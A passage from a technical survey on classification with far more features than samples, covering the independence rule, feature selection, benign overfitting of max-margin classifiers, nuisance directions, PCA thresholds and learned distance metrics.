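where K is the largest possible ratio between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. For uncorrelated features K is 1, and the limit is the Bayes error. For c = 4, the guaranteed accuracy is 97.7% at K = 1, 94.5% at K = 4, 88% at K = 10 and 76% at K = 30.

The failure of Fisher's rule is easiest to see when Σ is the identity. The eigenvectors of Σ̂ then point in random directions unrelated to Δ. The pseudo-inverse keeps at most 2(n − 1) of these directions, which on average contain a fraction 2(n − 1)/d of the squared shift. In the running example (n = 10, d = 1,000), this fraction is 1.8%, so a shift of length 4 shrinks to about 0.54. Even if Δ were known exactly, accuracy could not exceed about 61%. When Δ must be estimated as well as Σ, accuracy is about 53%, compared with 71% for the nearest-centroid rule.

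Ignoring correlations reduces accuracy most when half the squared shift, measured in standardised features, lies along the noisiest direction and half along the quietest. The earlier two-feature example is such a case, with c = 5 and K = 4. The optimal rule reached 99.4% there. The independence rule ignores the feature without a shift and reaches 97.7%, exactly the minimum accuracy guaranteed for these values of c and K.

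K stays bounded if the correlation between features falls off quickly with the distance between them. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between neighbouring features and halves with each further step, K is at most 9. If every pair of features has the same correlation, say 0.1, K is 112 at d = 1,000 and keeps growing, so the worst-case error of the independence rule also goes to 1/2. K is hard to estimate from few samples. Bickel and Levina estimated it at roughly 30 for a leukaemia data set, using the nonzero eigenvalues of the estimated correlation matrix. The independence rule did much better than Fisher's rule on these data.

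They also proposed a compromise for features that, unlike genes, have a natural order, such as neighbouring points in a texture. If the covariance between two features depends only on how far apart they are, the rule can average it over many pairs and set it to zero beyond a cutoff distance that grows slowly with n. With suitably smooth correlations, the rule's worst-case error approaches the Bayes error even when d is much larger than n.

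### Errors in the means

The theorem for the independence rule depends heavily on the third property, which forces the class means towards zero in later features. A statistician who knows the weights can therefore shrink the estimates of those means towards zero as well. The total squared error of the estimated means then vanishes as n grows, however many features there are. Shrinking the later features in Trunk's problem relied on the same kind of knowledge.

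The running example doesn't satisfy this restriction as d grows. With the origin halfway between the classes, each class mean has squared length 4. If the shift is spread evenly, the weighted sum is 4 times the average weight, which grows without limit. A shift confined to one feature also violates the restriction if that feature can be anywhere in the list.

Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*, dropped the restriction on the means and used the ordinary class averages. They assumed that the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is at most b, that (log d)/n and n/d go to zero, and that nδ² grows without limit. Here δ is the smallest allowed length of the shift after scaling every feature to unit variance. If δ²√(n/(2d)) approaches a constant C₀, the worst-case error of the independence rule approaches

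1 − Φ( C₀ / (2√b) ).

(This also requires nδ²/d to go to zero. The published theorem has that ratio upside down, which would make C₀ infinite.)

When C₀ is zero, which happens exactly when nδ⁴/d goes to zero, the rule does no better than random guessing. For uncorrelated features, the formula is the same as the nearest-centroid formula for the case where estimation error makes up nearly all of the length of Δ̂.

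Fan and Fan also proved that if δ²/d goes to zero and the variances are well behaved, the classification error after projecting the data onto a random direction approaches 1/2. In the running example at d = 1,000, the shift of 4 typically shrinks to about 0.1 along a random direction, while the noise along it has standard deviation 1. Even if the class means along that direction were known, average accuracy would be about 52%.

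They concluded that linear projections are likely to do poorly unless only a few features get substantial weight. This is too strong, because a trained direction is not random. With 1,000 samples per class, the nearest-centroid rule gives weight to all 1,000 features and reaches 97% accuracy, even when the shift is spread over all of them.

### Selecting features

If the shift is in only a few features, selecting them removes most of the accumulated error. Suppose the whole shift of 4 is in one of the 1,000 features and n = 10. The estimated shift in each feature has a standard deviation of √(2/10) = 0.45. The largest estimate among the 999 features with no shift is typically about 1.5 in size, far below 4, so picking the feature with the largest estimate almost always finds the right one. With a million features, the largest error would still be only about 2.2.

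If the shift is spread evenly, each feature shifts by 0.126, which is much smaller than the error in its estimate. The largest estimates then belong mostly to features with large errors, and dropping the other features loses part of the shift. The table gives the approximate accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule using only the features with the largest estimated shifts.

| features kept | whole shift in one feature | shift spread evenly |
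|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 52% |
| 10 | 92% | 55% |
| 100 | 78% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 71% | 71% |

When a classifier uses all 1,000 features, the two problems are equally hard. Feature selection depends on the axes in which the data were recorded, so it helps only if the shift is concentrated along a few of them.

Fan and Fan's procedure, FAIR, ranks features by the size of their t-statistic, the estimated shift divided by its standard error, and applies the independence rule to the top m. Under the nearest-centroid formula, the best m maximizes S²/(S + 2m/n), where S is the total squared shift of the top m features. FAIR estimates this quantity from the t-statistics and divides it by the largest eigenvalue of the selected features' correlation matrix to allow for correlated noise. Fan and Fan proved that the t-statistics can separate all the shifted features from the rest with probability approaching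 1. This holds even if d grows like an exponential of a small power of n, provided the shifts don't shrink too fast.

They simulated 4,500 correlated features with 30 training samples per class. About 90 features had shifted means, and very few shifts exceeded one standard deviation. With all the features, the independence rule had an error rate of 25.2%. Adding features in order of their t-statistics lowered the error to 1.3% at the best number of features, and ranking by the true shifts would have lowered it to 0.2%. FAIR chose about 30 features on average, with an error of 1.5%. Projecting onto random directions gave an error of 49.9%.

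They also compared FAIR with nearest shrunken centroids, an earlier selection method by Tibshirani and colleagues, on three gene-expression data sets. The last column gives the number of errors from always predicting the more common class in the test set.

| data set | genes | test samples | FAIR errors (genes used) | shrunken-centroid errors (genes used) | errors from always naming the common class |
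|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 7,129 | 34 | 1 (11) | 3 (21) | 14 |
| Lung cancer | 12,533 | 149 | 7 (31) | 11 (26) | 15 |
| Prostate cancer | about 12,600 | 34 | 9 (2) | 9 (6) | 9 |

The leukaemia result is strong, but on the prostate test set, which came from a different experiment, neither method made fewer errors than always answering "tumour". When Fan and Fan repeatedly split the data at random, the two methods had similar error rates on leukaemia and lung cancer, and FAIR did better on prostate cancer. The independence rule with all genes did clearly worse than either method on the leukaemia and lung data. Ignoring correlations had helped on the leukaemia data, and selecting genes as well helped further.

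### Classifiers that fit every training label

Large neural networks often fit every training label, including wrong ones, and still classify new data well, which is called benign overfitting. From 2020, theorists trying to understand it returned to linear rules with far more features than samples, because linear classifiers on Gaussian data are among the simplest models in which to study it.

Let N = 2n be the total number of training samples, with the origin halfway between the class means and each label yᵢ equal to +1 or −1. A weight vector w fits all the labels if yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is positive for every i. With Gaussian noise and d ≥ N, such a w exists for any labelling. The maximum-margin classifier, or hard-margin support vector machine, is the shortest w for which yᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ is at least 1 for every i. It is natural to study because gradient descent on the logistic loss, if run indefinitely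 on separable data, converges to its direction.

When d is much larger than N, this classifier nearly coincides with the nearest-centroid rule:

- Every training sample ends up exactly on the margin. The classifier is then the shortest solution of ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ = yᵢ for all i, called the minimum-norm interpolator.
- This solution is a weighted sum of the training samples, with weights (XXᵀ)⁻¹y, where the rows of X are the samples and XXᵀ contains their inner products.
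- The noise vectors are nearly orthogonal and have squared length near d, so XXᵀ is close to d times the identity plus a term from the mean shift. That term has the same sign pattern as the labels.
- The weights are therefore nearly proportional to the labels, and w points almost exactly from one class average to the other.

Wang and Thrampoulidis (2020) proved in *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* that, for Σ = I, the first step holds with high probability if d exceeds both 10N ln N + N − 1 and a constant times N√(ln 2N) δ. With ten samples per class (n = 10, N = 20), the first threshold is 618, and the running example exceeds it with d = 1,000. The resulting accuracy is 71%, the same as for the nearest-centroid rule.

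The approximation gets worse as d comes down towards N. The average eigenvalue of the inverse of the noise part of XXᵀ is then about 1/(d − N) instead of 1/d, which gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( √(1 − N/d) × δ² / (2√(δ² + 2d/n)) ).

The first factor resembles the Deev–Raudys factor √(1 − d/N) for Fisher's rule, and the second is the nearest-centroid formula. For the running example with 100 samples per class (N = 200), the two rules compare as follows.

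| d | minimum-norm interpolator | nearest centroid |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 78% | 96% |
| 650 | 89% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 91% |
| 10,000 | 71% | 71% |
| 100,000 | 57% | 57% |

Adding features that carry no information improves the interpolator until d is about 3.2N, because the extra features make it easier to fit the training labels without turning w far from Δ. Beyond that point, errors in the estimated shift outweigh this benefit, and performance falls. Wang and Thrampoulidis found the same rise and fall in simulations with 100 training samples and a fixed shift.

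The rise is a recovery from the poor performance near d = N, and the interpolator never outperforms the nearest-centroid rule in this example. With δ = 4 and d > N, the formula gives at most 89% accuracy for any number of samples.

### The ratio nδ⁴/d

Chatterji and Long (2020), in *Finite-sample Analysis of Interpolating Linear Classifiers in the Overparameterized Regime*, bounded the test error of the maximum-margin classifier by

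η + exp(−c δ⁴/d),

where η is the share of wrong labels and c is a constant. An adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, as long as η stays below a small constant. The noise must have independent components after a rotation, with tails no heavier than Gaussian and comparable variance overall. The theorem also needs d to be at least a large multiple of both nδ² and n² log n, and δ² to be at least a large multiple of log n.

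For fixed n, the bound approaches η if δ grows faster than d^(1/4), the boundary found for distance-based rules in the fixed-sample regime. But the bound does not improve with more samples. Cao, Gu and Belkin (2021), in *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures*, obtained the missing factor of n for data with correct labels. For Σ = I, their bound is

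exp( −c nδ⁴ / (nδ² + d) ).

The exponent is proportional to nδ⁴/d when d is much larger than nδ², and to δ², as for the best classifier, when d is much smaller than nδ². Cao and colleagues proved lower bounds of the same form for Gaussian data, so the result cannot be improved apart from constants. The result requires d to be at least a constant multiple of n², and δ to exceed a constant.

The shift therefore has to be large compared with (d/n)^(1/4). Increasing the number of samples per class from 10 to 1,000 lowers this threshold by a factor of about 3.2, much more than it does for one nearest neighbour.

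When the variances are unequal, trace(Σ²) largely replaces d in the exponent. Cao and colleagues worked out the case where the i-th variance is i^(−α) and n is fixed. δ has to grow faster than d^(1/4) when α = 0 and faster than d^(1/8) when α = 1/4. When α is between 1/2 and 1, any growth is enough because trace(Σ²) stays bounded.

When Σ = I, the ratio nδ⁴/d limits every classifier that doesn't know the direction of Δ in advance, not just those above. *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model* (Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen, 2021) builds on an earlier result for this case. If the shift has length at least δ but may point in any direction, the lowest achievable worst-case error is about exp(−A²/2), where A is the argument of Φ in the nearest-centroid formula. The nearest-centroid rule achieves this error, apart from lower-order terms. FAIR can do better only because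 it assumes that few features differ.

Minsker and colleagues then let Σ be unknown and found that the averaging rule is still optimal up to constants. Fisher's rule is not when there are at least as many features as samples, even if it is given the true Σ. Suppose one feature has a shift of 4 and unit noise, and the other 999 have no shift and noise with standard deviation 0.1. With ten samples per class, the unshifted features barely affect the nearest-centroid rule, which is right about 97% of the time. Fisher's rule scales them up to unit variance, which magnifies their errors tenfold relative to the shifted feature and lowers its accuracy to 71%.

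Fitting the labels exactly can also beat averaging if a few directions have much larger noise than the rest and the shift mostly avoids them. In the earlier data set where one direction has variance 1,000, with a shift of 4 perpendicular to it and ten samples per class, the average has a large error along the noisy direction, and nearest-centroid accuracy is about 52%. The minimum-norm interpolator reaches about 64%, because the inverse of XXᵀ reduces the weight of that direction about twentyfold. A ridge penalty on the length of w makes the interpolator worse here, since it moves it back towards the average.

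### Wrong labels and early stopping

A wrong label does limited harm in high dimension because each training sample's noise is nearly orthogonal to that of every other sample. A classifier can fit a mislabelled sample with only a small component of w along that sample's noise, and this barely affects its predictions on new samples because they have almost no component in that direction.

Hashimoto, Volgushev and Zwiernik (2025), in *Universality of Benign Overfitting in Binary Linear Classification*, worked out the cost when each label is flipped at random with probability η. For Σ = I, the bound on the error above η is proportional to

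ηn/d + 1/δ² + d/(nδ⁴).

The last term is the inverse of the familiar ratio. The formula for the weights shows why the first term doesn't shrink as the shift grows. When nδ² ≫ d ≫ n, the weights have size proportional to η for correctly labelled samples and 1 − η for mislabelled ones. With 5% of labels wrong, a mislabelled sample therefore has 19 times the weight of a correctly labelled one. The strong shift already puts the correctly labelled samples on the right side, so most of w is used to fit the mislabelled ones.

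Hashimoto and colleagues required only that certain moments of the noise be finite, and allowed the noise level to vary between samples. This covers Kent's example, in which a coin toss doubles the length of some samples. For Gaussian noise and a fixed η above zero, they proved that when d is much larger than n², the error approaches η if and only if δ grows faster than (d/n)^(1/4).

Their classifier has no intercept, so its boundary passes through the origin. Adding an intercept is the same as adding a feature that equals 1 in every sample, which makes the samples slightly less orthogonal. Kondo (2025), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers with a Bias Term*, found that the intercept leaves the threshold for δ unchanged when Σ = I. For some other covariances, the proof needs a larger total variance, especially when some labels are wrong, though this may be a limitation of the proof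 method.

In all these results, the shift has to keep growing for the error to approach its minimum. Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, studied the case of a fixed Mahalanobis distance, where the classes always overlap. They proved that in this case, when d is much larger than n, the error of every linear rule that fits all the training labels exceeds the Bayes error by at least order n/d. If d is of order n log n, the excess is at least of order 1/log n, so halving this lower bound requires squaring the number of samples.

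Stopping gradient descent before it fits all the labels can avoid this problem. If the i-th variance is proportional to 1/i², the excess error of the early-stopped rule shrinks like n^(−2/3), so halving it takes only 2.8 times as many samples. Buna and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, no classifier can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. In a simulation with 972 training samples, 3,888 features and 10% of labels flipped, the error fell during training and then rose as the classifier came closer to fitting every label. The stopping time in the theorem depends on the length of the best weight vector, Σ⁻¹Δ, which is unknown in practice. Buna and colleagues present the theorem as proof that a good stopping time exists and leave open how to find one from the data.

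The fast rate also requires the length of Σ⁻¹Δ to stay bounded, which limits where the shift can lie. The square of this length is the sum of (Δᵢ/λᵢ)² over the eigenvectors of Σ. Since the eigenvalues λᵢ go to zero, this is the same kind of restriction that Bickel and Levina placed on the means, with weights 1/λᵢ² that grow without limit. It allows almost no shift along the directions with little variance, where a given shift would be easiest to detect if those directions were known.

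## 2005 to 2012: strong directions of variation unrelated to class

Many data sets vary much more along a few directions than along the rest, for reasons unrelated to class. In face photographs, moving the lamp changes thousands of pixels at once. In gene-expression studies, laboratories process samples in batches, and a change of machine or reagent between batches shifts the measurements of many genes together. A nuisance direction is a direction in feature space with large variation of this kind. It spreads distances out, but it also makes neighbours less informative about class.

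### Comparing two neighbours under any covariance

Take one training sample per class again, and let D be, as before, the query's squared distance to the wrong-class sample minus that to the right-class sample. For noise with covariance Σ, D still has mean δ², but its variance changes from 12d + 8δ² to

Suppose two Gaussian classes share a covariance Σ and their means differ by Δ. A point's squared distance to a random member of the other class, minus its squared distance to a random member of its own class, has variance 12 trace(Σ²) + 8ΔᵀΣΔ. Because trace(Σ²) adds up squared variances, one direction with variance 10,000 contributes as much to it as 100 million uncorrelated features with unit variance.

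Suppose one of the 1,000 features in the running example has variance v = 10,000 and the mean shift of 4 lies entirely in the others. The effective dimension falls from 1,000 to 1.2, and the relative spread of squared distances rises from 4.5% to 129%. The optimal linear rule with known Σ gives the noisy feature no weight and still reaches 97.7% accuracy. If D were normal, the nearest-neighbour classifier's accuracy would be 50.02%.

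That figure is too low, because a single feature now supplies almost all of the variance and D is far from normal. Let a, b and c be the values of this feature in the wrong-class sample, the right-class sample and the query. Its contribution to D is

(a − c)² − (b − c)² = (a − b)(a + b − 2c).

The two factors are independent normal variables with variances 2v and 6v, so the contribution equals √12 · v · g · h, where g and h are independent standard normal variables. Such a product is close to zero far more often than a normal variable with the same variance, and when it is, the other features decide the comparison. For a fixed h the product is normal, which gives

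accuracy ≈ average over h of Φ( δ² / √(12(d − 1) + 8δ² + 12v²h²) ).

| nuisance variance, v | effective dimension | accuracy if D were normal | accuracy from the product form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 55.8% | 55.8% |
| 100 | 110 | 51.8% | 52.9% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 50.02% | 50.10% |

The comparison is informative mainly when the two training samples have almost the same nuisance value or the query's value lies about halfway between theirs, because one factor is then near zero. In photographs, this would mean two training faces under the same lighting, or a query lit from halfway between their two lamps.

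More training samples help some rules much more than others. These are the approximate accuracies with 1,000 samples per class.

| rule | no nuisance direction | one direction with variance 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| one nearest neighbour | 66% | 62% |
| nearest centroid | 97% | 53% |
| Fisher's rule | 91% | 91% |

Using a single nearest neighbour loses little accuracy, because many of the 2,000 samples have a nuisance value close to the query's, and the nearest neighbour is usually one of them. The nearest-centroid rule doesn't benefit from this. Its estimated shift has an error of about 4.5 along the nuisance direction, as large as the true shift, and the query's noise in that direction has a standard deviation of 100. Fisher's rule does equally well in both columns because rescaling a feature does not change its decisions.

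Nearest-neighbour classification works only if there are few nuisance directions. With ten directions of variance 10,000, almost no training sample is close to the query in all ten, and the accuracy of the one-nearest-neighbour classifier falls back to about 50.1%. Yet the effective dimension is 10, higher than with one such direction.

### Strong directions in gene-expression data

*Distance-based classifier by data transformation for high-dimension, strongly spiked eigenvalue models* (Aoshima and Yata, 2017) estimates how much of the variation in six gene-expression data sets lies along the leading eigenvector of each class's covariance matrix Σ. The table gives that eigenvector's share of trace(Σ) and of trace(Σ²), with one value per class in each cell. Dividing the second share by the square of the first gives the effective dimension.

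| data set | genes | share of trace(Σ) | share of trace(Σ²) | effective dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy tissues | 1,413 | 64%, 23% | 99.5%, 58% | 2, 11 |
| Colon cancer | 2,000 | 15%, 16% | 57%, 52% | 24, 21 |
| Breast cancer, 168 patients | 2,905 | 11%, 8% | 30%, 36% | 26, 53 |
| Lymphoma | 7,129 | 22%, 39% | 71%, 96% | 15, 6 |
| Myeloma | 12,625 | 4%, 4% | 28%, 27% | 196, 220 |
| Breast cancer, 128 samples | 47,293 | 9%, 9% | 50%, 40% | 61, 56 |

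Even in the myeloma data, the leading direction has only 4% of the variance but contributes more than a quarter of trace(Σ²), and therefore of the main noise term in a neighbour comparison. Some of these directions probably reflect real biology. For example, the first class of healthy tissues combines placenta and blood, and the difference between the two could account for much of that class's leading direction. But this difference does not help separate the class from the other tissues.

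Aoshima and Yata call a covariance strongly spiked if the leading eigenvector's share of trace(Σ²) does not vanish as d grows. The usual normal approximation for the nearest-centroid score then fails, as it did for D. Their condition for the error to vanish also becomes much stricter, because nδ⁴ must be large compared with the square of the leading eigenvalue. In the example with v = 10,000, n must be large compared with 390,000.

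Other strong directions come from the measurement process. According to *Revisiting batch effect correction*, molecular data from identical blood samples can differ substantially when a laboratory analyses them in separate batches. The harm depends on how the classes are divided among the batches. Suppose one of two batches is shifted by 10 units relative to the other, in a direction perpendicular to Δ. If each batch contains half of each class, the shift adds a variance of 25 along that direction, which a classifier can learn to ignore.

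If all of class 0 is in the first batch and all of class 1 is in the second, the batch change looks like part of the mean shift. A nearest-centroid rule trained on plenty of such data would label more samples from the same design almost perfectly. But it would assign almost every new sample from the first batch to class 0, whatever its true class. Subtracting each batch's average would not help, because it would also remove the difference between the classes.

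### Finding the classes without labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions of largest variance without using labels. It can find the mean shift when nothing else varies more strongly. In the running example, the class means lie 2 units on either side of their midpoint. This adds δ²/4 = 4 to the noise variance of 1 along Δ, for a total of 5, while every perpendicular direction has variance 1.

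With few samples, however, chance produces directions of even larger variance. For pure noise, the largest eigenvalue of the estimated covariance matrix is close to (1 + √(d/N))², where N is the total number of samples. At d = 1,000 and N = 20 it is about 65, and a true variance of 5 is invisible. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found exactly how large a true eigenvalue has to be for the largest estimated one to separate from the noise. The critical value is 1 + √(d/N). For two classes with unit noise, the condition is therefore

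δ²/4 > √(d/N).

In the running example at d = 1,000, this requires at least 63 samples. With 200 samples, the largest noise eigenvalue is about 10.5, and the eigenvalue for the class direction is about 11.3.

Baik and colleagues proved their theorem for complex-valued Gaussian data with at least as many samples as features, and conjectured the same critical value for real data. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, extended the limits of the eigenvalues to real and non-Gaussian data and to data with more features than samples. In a simulation with 1,000 features and 2,000 samples, the predicted estimates for true eigenvalues of 3 and 4 were 3.75 and 4.67, and the actual estimates were 3.78 and 4.59. Bloemendal and Virág (2010), in *Limits of spiked random matrices I*, later proved what had been conjectured about the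 random fluctuations near the critical value for real data with one strong direction.

The leading component's direction changes at the same point. Ahn (2006), in *High Dimension, Low Sample Size Data Analysis*, cites a result by Debashis Paul for the angle θ between a true eigenvector and its estimate. Below the threshold, the two become perpendicular as d and N grow together. Above it, writing γ for d/N and τ for δ²/4,

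cos² θ → (1 − γ/τ²) / (1 + γ/τ).

Paul's proof covers d < N, but the formula also holds for larger d. Classifying along a direction at angle θ to Δ gives accuracy Φ((δ/2) cos θ), so we can compare PCA with the nearest-centroid rule, which uses the labels. PCA does not use labels, so the table assumes that someone names its two groups correctly afterwards.

| samples in total, N | leading component, no labels | nearest centroid, with labels |
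|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 50% | 71% |
| 62 | about 50% | 81% |
| 100 | 74% | 86% |
| 200 | 87% | 91% |
| 2,000 | 97% | 97% |

Labels matter most when there are few samples. Squaring the threshold condition gives Nδ⁴/d > 16, so PCA depends on the same ratio as linear classifiers trained with labels. Those classifiers improve gradually as the ratio grows, while PCA does not detect the class difference until the ratio passes 16.

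The limit of √(d/N) applies when the shift is spread over many features. If the shift affects only s features, and s is much smaller than N, *Phase Transitions for High Dimensional Clustering and Related Problems* (2015) puts the statistical limit for detecting the two classes at δ²/4 of order √(s/N).

With many clusters, too, the data can contain enough information to find the clusters below the spectral threshold, as *Information-theoretic bounds and phase transitions in clustering, sparse PCA, and submatrix localization* (2016) shows. The paper conjectures that doing so is computationally hard. *Phase transitions and optimal algorithms in high-dimensional Gaussian mixture clustering* (2016) finds a gap between the best possible method and known algorithms when there are more than 4 + 2√(N/d) clusters, which is seven or more when the numbers of samples and features are equal.

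### When the leading component is the nuisance direction

If a nuisance direction has more variance than the class direction, PCA finds the nuisance direction first. Wang, Yan and Díaz (2020), in *Efficient Clustering for Stretched Mixtures*, give an example with only two features. The class means are at +1 and −1 on the first feature, where the noise has variance 0.1, and the second feature is pure noise with variance 10. The best classification rule is right 99.9% of the time, but the leading component is the second feature, which is unrelated to class, and collecting more data does not change this.

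In the example with v = 10,000, the nuisance direction accounts for 91% of the total variance. An analyst who keeps enough components to explain 90% of the variance would keep only that one, and no classifier could then do better than 50% accuracy. Twenty samples are enough to estimate the nuisance direction to within about 4° but too few for PCA to detect the classes. With 200 samples, the class direction appears as the second component, but an analyst couldn't tell from the variances that it separates the classes.

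Real data can have several stronger components. A plot in lecture slides from the Australian Mathematical Sciences Institute (2014) shows 12 gene-sequencing runs from treated and untreated zebrafish along the first two components. According to the slides, the biology is not evident in either component.

The alternative is to drop the leading components and keep the rest. If the nuisance direction in the example is known exactly, dropping it raises the accuracy with one training sample per class from 50.1% to 55.8%, the same as with unit noise. Estimating the direction from 20 separate samples gives an error of 4°, which leaves a nuisance variance of about 50 and an accuracy of 54%. With 1,000 samples per class, dropping the estimated component raises the accuracy of the nearest-centroid rule from 53% to about 97%. Fisher's rule, which estimates the whole covariance matrix when only one direction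 needs correcting, reaches 91%.

Aoshima and Yata's classifier works in this way, with a correction for the error in the estimated directions. In their simulation, the leading direction had variance d^(2/3), the second had variance √d, and the smaller class had about d^(2/5) samples. At d = 8,192, the smaller class has 37 samples and the second direction has a variance of only about 90. The remaining features add about 228 to each estimated eigenvalue, so the estimated second direction has a squared cosine of only 0.28 with the true one. Dropping the directions estimated by ordinary PCA worked worse than dropping the true ones. Aoshima and Yata subtracted the noise's contribution from the eigenvalues and adjusted the components to match. When d was large, this brought the error rate close to the rate for the true directions.

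Dropping components is safe only if they carry little class information. In the running example with 2,000 samples and no nuisance direction, the leading component contains 86% of the squared mean shift, and dropping it would lower the best possible accuracy from 97.7% to 77%. Oytam, Sobhanmanesh and colleagues warn in *Risk-conscious correction of batch effects* (2016) that any attempt to remove batch effects also loses some biological signal. Their method, Harman, removes as much batch variation as it can while limiting the risk of losing biological signal to a fraction that the user sets.

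Wang and colleagues proposed a different way to find the classes without labels, which looks for a weighted sum of the features whose values gather around −1 and +1. It does this by minimising a loss that has a minimum at each of these points. A direction whose values form one broad cloud fits this pattern badly, however large its variance. They proved that a form of gradient descent finds a nearly optimal rule when the number of samples exceeds a constant multiple of d. But the proof assumes that the noise has heavier tails than a Gaussian and that all variances stay bounded.

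### Whitening within classes

Labels make it possible to separate class differences from other variation. Subtracting each class's average from its own samples leaves only non-class variation, whose covariance matrix estimates Σ. Multiplying the features by Σ^(−1/2) then scales the noise to unit variance in every direction. Euclidean distance after this step, called within-class whitening, is the Mahalanobis distance. Relevant component analysis, a method from 2002, applies the same idea when it is known only that some groups of samples, such as several photographs of one unnamed person, share a class.

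Without labels, whitening has to use the covariance of all samples together. This gives every direction the same total variance, so PCA can no longer find the class direction.

Whitening removes the effect of a nuisance direction, but the distance still includes the many weakly noisy features. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) keeps only the directions in which the class means differ most relative to the noise. For two classes, this is the single direction of Fisher's rule. The table compares these transformations for v = 10,000 and one training sample per class, assuming that Σ and Δ are known when the transformation is chosen.

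| distance | nearest-neighbour accuracy |
|---|---|
| Euclidean | 50.1% |
| Euclidean without the nuisance direction | 55.8% |
| Euclidean after whitening | 55.8% |
| along the direction of Fisher's rule only | 94.7% |

In practice, both transformations have to be estimated, and whitening, like Fisher's rule, can then amplify noisy directions. Weinberger and Saul (2009), in *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*, therefore advise reducing the data with PCA first. The table gives their test error rates for several distances, with each point classified by a vote of its three nearest neighbours. Every error-rate column after the first is based on principal components, or on all the features if there were few.

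| data set | training samples | raw features | principal components | within-class whitening | LDA | learned large-margin metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yale faces | 1,690 | 29.2% | 10.8% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 5.9% |
| Olivetti faces | 280 | 6.0% | 2.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 3.3% |
| Spoken letters | 6,238 | 9.0% | 8.6% | 5.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Newsgroup posts | 13,179 | 48.6% | 18.2% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 15.0% |
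| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 5.9% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Wine | 106 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 8.7% |

The Yale photographs show 38 people, most of them under 64 extreme lighting conditions, and are the table's clearest example of strong variation unrelated to class. Weinberger and Saul followed standard practice for these images by discarding the five leading components, which mostly reflect lighting, and kept a few hundred others. The error fell from 29.2% to 10.8%, but the figures don't separate the effect of dropping the first five components from the effect of dropping the many weak ones. Whitening then more than halved the remaining error.

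On the Olivetti faces, whitening instead more than tripled the error. The training set has seven photographs of each of 40 people, so subtracting the class averages leaves 240 independent differences to estimate a covariance matrix in 200 dimensions. This is close to the point where the estimate breaks down, as Fisher's rule does when d approaches the number of samples.

Too little data can't explain the result for handwritten digits, which had 60,000 samples for 164 components. Whitening assumes that each class is a single cloud with the same shape as the others, but people write the same digit in several distinct ways. It also enlarges directions with little variance, which may contain mostly noise. Whitening probably helped so much on the wine data because the 13 features are on very different scales, and the one with the largest values otherwise dominates Euclidean distance.

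### Learning a distance from labelled neighbours

Nearest-neighbour classification doesn't need all samples of a class to be close together. It is enough that each sample's few nearest neighbours share its label. Weinberger, Blitzer and Saul (2005), in an earlier paper with the same title, used this to learn a distance of the form ‖L(x − y)‖, where L is a matrix. The method works in three steps:

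- For each training sample, choose k target neighbours, usually the k samples of its own class that are closest in Euclidean distance.
- Penalise the squared distance ‖L(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² between each sample xᵢ and its target neighbours xⱼ.
- For every sample xₗ of another class, add a penalty of 1 + ‖L(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − ‖L(xᵢ − xₗ)‖² whenever this is positive. It is positive unless xₗ is farther from xᵢ than the target neighbour by a margin of at least 1 in squared distance.

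The total penalty is convex in M = LᵀL, so an algorithm can find the best M without getting stuck in a local minimum. Unlike whitening, the method can shrink any direction that brings samples of other classes too close, regardless of its variance.

The matrix M has as many distinct entries as a covariance matrix, which means 32.5 million for the 8,064 pixels of a Yale photograph but only 20,100 for 200 principal components. PCA therefore reduces overfitting as well as computing time, but it can discard useful directions. On the newsgroup posts, a linear support vector machine trained on all 20,000 word counts had an error rate of 8.0%, compared with 15.0% for the learned distance on 200 components.

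The learned distance improved on plain principal components in five of the six data sets in the table and was slightly worse on the sixth, the Olivetti faces. Weinberger and Saul found generally larger gains on larger data sets. In the 2005 experiments, only the smallest data set, with 106 training samples, showed no improvement, which Weinberger and colleagues attributed to overfitting. For the Yale faces, Weinberger and Saul held back 30% of the training data to decide when to stop training.

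Choosing target neighbours by Euclidean distance is a weakness when a nuisance direction is strong. If lighting dominates that distance, the targets for a photograph will mostly be pictures of the same person under similar lighting, and the first penalty will do little to bring together pictures of that person under different lighting. Choosing new targets with the learned distance and training again lowered the error on the Yale faces from 5.9% to 5.5%, but raised it from 3.3% to 4.8% on the much smaller Olivetti set.

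Weinberger and Saul also constructed an example in which the direction with the largest within-class variance is the one that distinguishes the classes. Two classes form alternating vertical stripes, in two groups far apart horizontally. The gap between the groups gives each class a large horizontal variance, so whitening shrinks horizontal distances, although a point's horizontal position determines its stripe. Whitening raised the error from 6.9% to 27.6%, whereas the large-margin method lowered it to 3.7%.

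A single linear transformation does not work for every arrangement of classes. When Weinberger and Saul placed two classes on concentric circles, nearest-neighbour classification with one learned distance misclassified every training point. Splitting the data into three clusters and learning a separate distance for each reduced the error to zero.

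## 2010 to 2024: distances can concentrate and still carry the class

From 2010 onward, several groups revised the claim that nearest neighbours become meaningless when distances concentrate. Using data with known clusters, labels or true positions, they checked whether the nearest samples were the right ones. This depended mainly on how informative the features were, and much less on how similar the distances were.

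### Relevant and irrelevant features

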